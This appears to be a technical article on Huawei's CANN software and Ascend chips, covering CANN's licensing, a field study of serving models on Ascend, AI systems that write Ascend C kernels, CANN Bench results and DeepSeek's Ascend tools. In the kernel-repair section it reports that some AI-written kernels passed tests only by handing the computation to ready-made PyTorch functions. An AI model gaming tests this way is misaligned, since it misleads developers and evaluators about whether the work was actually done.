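Nvidia's licence agreement for the CUDA Toolkit has long had a similar restriction, allowing developers to use the toolkit only for applications that run in systems with Nvidia GPUs. Huawei's wording is so close that CANN's licence looks more like this kind of vendor agreement, extended to source code, than like a conventional open-source licence.

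| | CANN licence 2.0 | CUDA Toolkit licence | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Users may read, change and distribute it | Mostly closed, apart from samples and some headers | Users may read, change and distribute it |
| Permitted hardware | Systems with Huawei AI processors | Systems with Nvidia GPUs | Any |
| Breach of terms | Huawei may end the licence at once | Nvidia allows 30 days to correct most breaches | Sets no procedure |
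| Lawsuit by the user | Any suit alleging that CANN infringes the user's rights can end the whole licence | A suit against Nvidia over the toolkit can end the whole licence | A patent suit over the software ends only the user's patent licence |

Nvidia's term against translation layers forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of CUDA's tools in order to translate it for another maker's platform. The term is narrower than many summaries suggest, because it applies to compiled programs. A company can still rewrite its own CUDA source code for Ascend. CANN's licence has no separate rule on translation layers, but clause 3.1 would prevent anyone from using CANN's code to build one for a rival chip.

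Nvidia has also released some components on freer terms than Huawei's. Its communication library NCCL has a permissive open-source licence, and AMD built its own library, RCCL, from that code. Clause 3.1 would forbid a rival from doing the same with any library released under the CANN licence.

### Repair without an easier exit

The hardware restriction has little effect at first on a company that already runs Ascend chips. Its engineers can fix CANN themselves and either share their fixes or keep them private. They can also write a faster operator by starting from Huawei's version, which CUDA's users cannot do with Nvidia's closed libraries. Each improvement also helps Huawei, which plans to make its money from hardware.

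The restriction also protects Huawei's investment. Other Chinese AI chip makers need operator libraries too. If CANN were licensed under Apache 2.0, they could adapt its libraries and compete with Ascend for the same customers. Huawei has an understandable reason to exclude them, and it might have published less without the restriction.

But the same restriction means that users' own work can tie them to Huawei's chips. If a company improves CANN's operators, the licence bars it from using the resulting code on another maker's chips, even if Ascend chips become too expensive or Huawei cannot supply enough of them. Dissatisfied users can fork CANN, or continue it independently from a copy of the code, as they can with conventional open-source software. But the licence allows their version to be used only with Huawei's processors, and Huawei can end the licence if they break its terms.

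Huawei and its customers will probably do most of the work on CANN's core, because competing chipmakers have little reason to contribute to code that the licence bars them from using. Linux receives code from competing companies because its licence allows all of them to use the result.

A company that moves from Nvidia to Ascend can therefore repair much of its software, but leaving Huawei later would be no easier. It can reduce this risk by writing its kernels in Triton or TileLang, which Huawei supports and which also work on other makers' chips. If it switched to those chips, it would have to rewrite any kernels in Ascend C and any changes it had made to CANN's own libraries.

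## How CANN has performed in use during 2026

Few people outside Huawei have published detailed accounts of running large models on Ascend. Zheng Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) is one such account. It describes two deployments on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips, each with 64 GB of memory.

Both deployments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model built from many expert subnetworks. In one, the model scored the answers of twenty other language models to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. It took about 300 GB in an eight-bit format. The other deployment joined the language model to an image encoder and tested the combination on questions about pictures. The combined model took about 540 GB in a 16-bit format.

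The model's attention design lets at most eight chips share a layer, so Yu ran two copies of the judge, each on eight chips. The vision model did not fit on eight chips, so Yu put its earlier layers on one group of eight and its later layers on the other.

### Faults in the serving plugin

Yu served the models with vLLM, a widely used open-source program that handles requests from many users at once. A plugin called vLLM-Ascend replaces parts of vLLM with versions for Ascend and uses CANN through torch_npu. Neither model started until Yu patched the plugin's source code. The two deployments needed twelve patches in all.

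Many of the defects came from combinations that the plugin's developers had not tested. Their reference deployment handled only text and kept all layers in one group of chips. When Yu split the vision model in two, the plugin looked for a weight on chips that did not hold it, and it inserted the image data in both halves instead of only the first. It also reserved memory for one part of the attention calculation only when the model was text-only, so the vision model started normally but crashed on its first real request.

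One defect corrupted the output without causing a crash. DeepSeek's model carries several parallel streams of intermediate values from layer to layer. At the boundary between the two groups of chips, the plugin merged these streams and then copied the result back into each. Yu recommends comparing intermediate results with those of a trusted implementation, because the model can launch successfully despite such an error.

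Yu also turned off features that normally increase speed. On the vision model, one divided the intermediate data among the chips but left the image data whole, so the sizes no longer matched. Another, a fused kernel that sends tokens to their experts, needed token numbers that were missing when the plugin measured memory use with image data. Yu found it safest to run the judge without speculative decoding, in which a small draft component guesses the next tokens and the full model checks them.

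### Faults in CANN itself

The patches could not repair CANN's kernels. Under sustained load, the chips intermittently stopped with errors in their AI Cores or Vector units. According to the error messages, a transfer engine had tried to reach an address outside the chip's main memory. Each fault killed the process serving the model. Yu suspects the faults come from rare cases in CANN's operator library, since they depended on the load and the shapes of the data. However, Yu could not isolate a cause from the serving software.

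The diagnostic tools in CANN's open runtime might have helped narrow down the cause, but Yu instead relied on a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. Starting the service took several minutes, so each failure made it unavailable for at least that long.

Graph compilation was also immature. CANN can record a sequence of operators and replay it, which avoids launching each one separately. Yu ran the vision model without this feature to prevent failures during recording. The judge ran with it, but the software warned that the feature was experimental and could exhaust memory or hang. PyTorch's compiler, which generates fused kernels for new combinations of operators, did not work in this setup.

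The judge's total throughput peaked at about four concurrent request streams. At six or more, dozens of requests queued, more timed out, and total throughput fell. Yu blames CANN's operator library and the scheduler without separating their effects. Huawei's specialists had generated far more replies at once on each chip in CloudMatrix384, although with a different model and their own kernels. The software and its configuration therefore probably limited the judge's throughput more than the chips did.

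Yu reports that both models eventually ran correctly. The vision model scored 57.8 per cent on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and 48.0 per cent on the harder MMMU-Pro. These scores matched or exceeded those from the model's original software. Yu published no comparable check for the judge model.

The study covers one machine, one release series of the plugin and two models, which Yu chose partly because they strain the software. Simpler models would probably cause fewer problems, and later releases may have fixed some of the defects. The speed measurements are rough, and Yu did not run the same workloads on Nvidia chips. Yu concludes that engineering work, rather than hardware, is the main cost of using Ascend, but measures that work by the number of patches, not by hours or money.

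### Teaching AI models to write Ascend C

AI models could relieve the shortage of people who can write and repair kernels, but at first they wrote very few Ascend kernels correctly. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites published tests in which models got 44.2 to 52.6 per cent of CUDA kernels right in one attempt, but at most 2.1 per cent of Ascend C kernels.

The models' training data contained little public Ascend C code, and the models also applied CUDA conventions to Ascend C. For example, their code relied on the hardware to combine neighbouring threads' memory accesses, as a GPU does, but Ascend C requires explicit copies aligned to 32 bytes. An Ascend C operator also needs two matching parts, one that plans the tiles on the host processor and one that computes on the chip.

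A kernel can run and still fail its test for an obscure reason. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel, written by an AI model, that computed a running total in four-byte numbers. CANN's reference version rounds to two bytes after every addition, so the more precise total drifted from the expected answer, and the kernel failed the test until three lines of code fixed the mismatch.

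Specialised methods brought large gains. According to *CANN Bench*, AscendKernelGen, a model trained on worked examples of Ascend programming and on feedback from real chips, raised the compilation rate on its second difficulty level from 0 to 95.5 per cent. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts compiles, whether or not the kernel gives the right answer.

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoKernel, a system that leaves the model unchanged but gives it a memory of earlier attempts. EvoKernel learns which examples help at each stage of the work. It raised correctness from 11 to 83 per cent on an Ascend version of a test set first written for CUDA.

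Qiu and colleagues instead supplied expert notes on Ascend's memory limits, tiling and functions. The share of attempts that produced a working kernel rose from 57 to 86 per cent for operators that process each element separately. All their methods failed every time on one operator that adds a short array to every row of a larger one.

Sun and colleagues used an AI agent to try to repair 27 kernels that ran but gave wrong results, all written by CANNBot, Huawei's set of AI agents for CANN. Their agent fixed 66.7 per cent of them, while CANNBot succeeded on 25.9 per cent when it started from scratch. The comparison favours repair somewhat, because the team chose operators on which CANNBot had already failed. The team also rejected up to a third of the apparent successes in some configurations, including kernels that passed only because the calculation had been moved to ready-made PyTorch functions.

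### CANN Bench and its first results

These teams used different tests, so their percentages cannot be compared. Huawei built CANN Bench as a common test. Each of its 53 operators has a specification, a reference program and 20 public test cases, for a total of 1,060 public cases. Huawei keeps another 80 cases per operator private so that nobody can tune a kernel to known inputs.

An operator earns 20 points if its kernel compiles. Each correct case earns 30 points plus up to 50 for speed, and the benchmark averages these points over all the cases. The speed score *s* depends on the kernel's time *T*, the time *B* of CANN's existing version and a calculated hardware limit *L*:

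```
s = (B - L) / ((T - L) + (B - L))
```

If CANN's version takes 10 microseconds, the limit is 4 and the new kernel takes 7, *s* is 6/9, or 0.67. An operator with this result in every case scores 83. A correct kernel that only matches CANN's speed scores 75.

Huawei published no model results with the benchmark, but two teams published some in October 2026. In *Beyond Experience*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared their system, AscendEvolve, with two general methods. Reflexion has a model learn from notes on its failures, and OpenEvolve repeatedly varies and selects programs. The table gives the percentage of public cases each method got right and its total score.

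| Operators | Reflexion | OpenEvolve | AscendEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: single vector operations | 96.3 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Level 2: combined vector operations | 99.1 | 77.5 | 85.6 |
| Level 3: matrix and vector operations | 61.2 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| Level 4: closely coordinated matrix and vector work | 4.4 | 1.3 | 35.0 |
| All levels | 69.3 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| Total score | 64.0 | 60.9 | 71.4 |

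AscendEvolve got no more cases right overall than Reflexion, but it scored higher because its kernels were faster and it did better on the hardest level, where the general methods nearly always failed. Reflexion's result suggests that a current model can write many simple Ascend kernels if it can test its code and try again.

The totals should be read with some caution. All three methods averaged more than 100 points on the easiest level, which is possible under the published formula only if some kernels ran faster than the calculated hardware limit. CANN Bench treats such results as a reason to check the limit or the timing.

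Huawei's own system, CAKE, did better. Pan and colleagues report that on an Ascend 950PR it passed all the public cases and 98.28 per cent of the hidden ones, with a mean score of 78.63. Its kernels were on average 1.334 times as fast as the baseline. Several Huawei engineers built both the system and the benchmark, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

In one example, CAKE took 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to language models to cut a complex operator's running time by 46.6 per cent, but the resulting kernel still took on average 12.6 times as long as the calculated minimum. It failed 12 of 20 cases when the team first submitted it for grading. The development chip had 48 Vector units and the grading chip had 40, and the two parts of the program no longer used the buffer consistently.

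Much of this work used CANN's public code. AscendEvolve searches Huawei's operator libraries, manuals and header files for methods that its model would not produce on its own. Without this collection, its score on the third level fell by almost half. Another system, AscendOptimizer, started from 127 operators in a public CANN repository and made them 1.19 times as fast on average. Huawei also used CANN's repositories as a source for the benchmark's definitions and reference programs.

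### DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

DeepSeek, which had reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend in 2025, released a set of programming tools for the chips on September 30, 2026. The main one is a version of TileLang, an open language for writing kernels. It wraps the low-level instructions of Ascend C in simpler commands, according to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (Yang Liang, 2026). Kernels written in it still rely on CANN.

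Five libraries accompany it, each the counterpart of one that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia chips:

- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- DeepEP moves data among large numbers of chips.
- TileKernels supplies routine vector calculations and memory operations.
- FlashMLA computes sparse attention, in which the model consults only part of a long text.
- DeepSelect picks out the data that a later step needs.

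DeepSeek said the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, but its announcement, as Long Yue quotes it in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, includes no timings. DeepSeek credited Huawei's team with unreserved support and said the two companies worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips.

The announcement also says that most of the operators used to train DeepSeek's V4 models are written in TileLang. In context, this describes how DeepSeek first proved the language on Nvidia chips, not training on Ascend. DeepSeek says separately that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart. That removes one obstacle to training on Ascend, but does not show that DeepSeek has trained a large model there.

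### Live traffic on the Ascend 950

The evidence for inference is stronger. On October 20, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its large-scale services, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On December 1, it added the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. These chips already handle substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

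DeepSeek published figures for two hours of this traffic. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of the reply was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (Ye Xiaodan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan per chip card per hour at off-peak prices. That figure depends on DeepSeek's own prices and leaves out its costs.

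Caching does much to shorten the wait. Results from earlier requests covered 97.2 per cent of the input, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. In the same article Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, notes that DeepSeek has not fully released its distributed cache, its software for coordinating prefill and decode, or its load balancer for copies of the model. Outsiders would have to build these themselves to match the figures.

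Even so, DeepSeek, a major AI company, now serves paying customers on Ascend at a good speed. Yu had struggled five months earlier with an older model from the same family, using older chips and a general-purpose plugin. DeepSeek wrote its own kernels and scheduling software, with help from Huawei's engineers. Its two-hour sample does not include the rate of device faults, so it does not show whether the crashes Yu met have become rare.

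### A portable language and a small community

TileLang could bring more developers to Ascend. A team that already uses it on Nvidia chips can keep the language and much of its workflow, without first learning Ascend C. A commentator told the state-run Global Times that most inference software had long been tuned for CUDA, which left Chinese chipmakers to do the adapting (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepSeek's tools now reduce that work.

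But TileLang also makes it easier for customers to leave Ascend. DeepSeek hopes that the Ascend version will serve as a model for other AI chips, and Zhong expects shared languages and frameworks to reduce the cost of switching between Chinese chipmakers. If a rival supports TileLang well, customers' kernels and skills will no longer tie them to CANN. Ascend chips would still need CANN, but customers would have less reason to keep using Ascend.

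How far this goes depends on how well kernels tuned for one chip run on others. Leiphone's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* says one set of code can run on every chip. DeepSeek claims only that each of its operators has an Ascend counterpart. The CAKE kernel that failed when the number of Vector units changed suggests that developers will still need to adjust code for each chip, even with a common language.

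DeepSeek published DeepInfer in its own repository under the Apache 2.0 licence, so makers of other chips may reuse the code, which CANN's licence would forbid. Some of the most valuable third-party work on Ascend is therefore being developed outside CANN's official community. Huawei's counts of repositories and operators do not measure how much of the published code came from outsiders. Yu describes the community around Ascend as small and its public documentation as thin.

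Demand for Ascend depends on US export controls as well as the quality of its software. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies that lose access to Nvidia chips abroad will have more reason to use Ascend, whatever they think of CANN.
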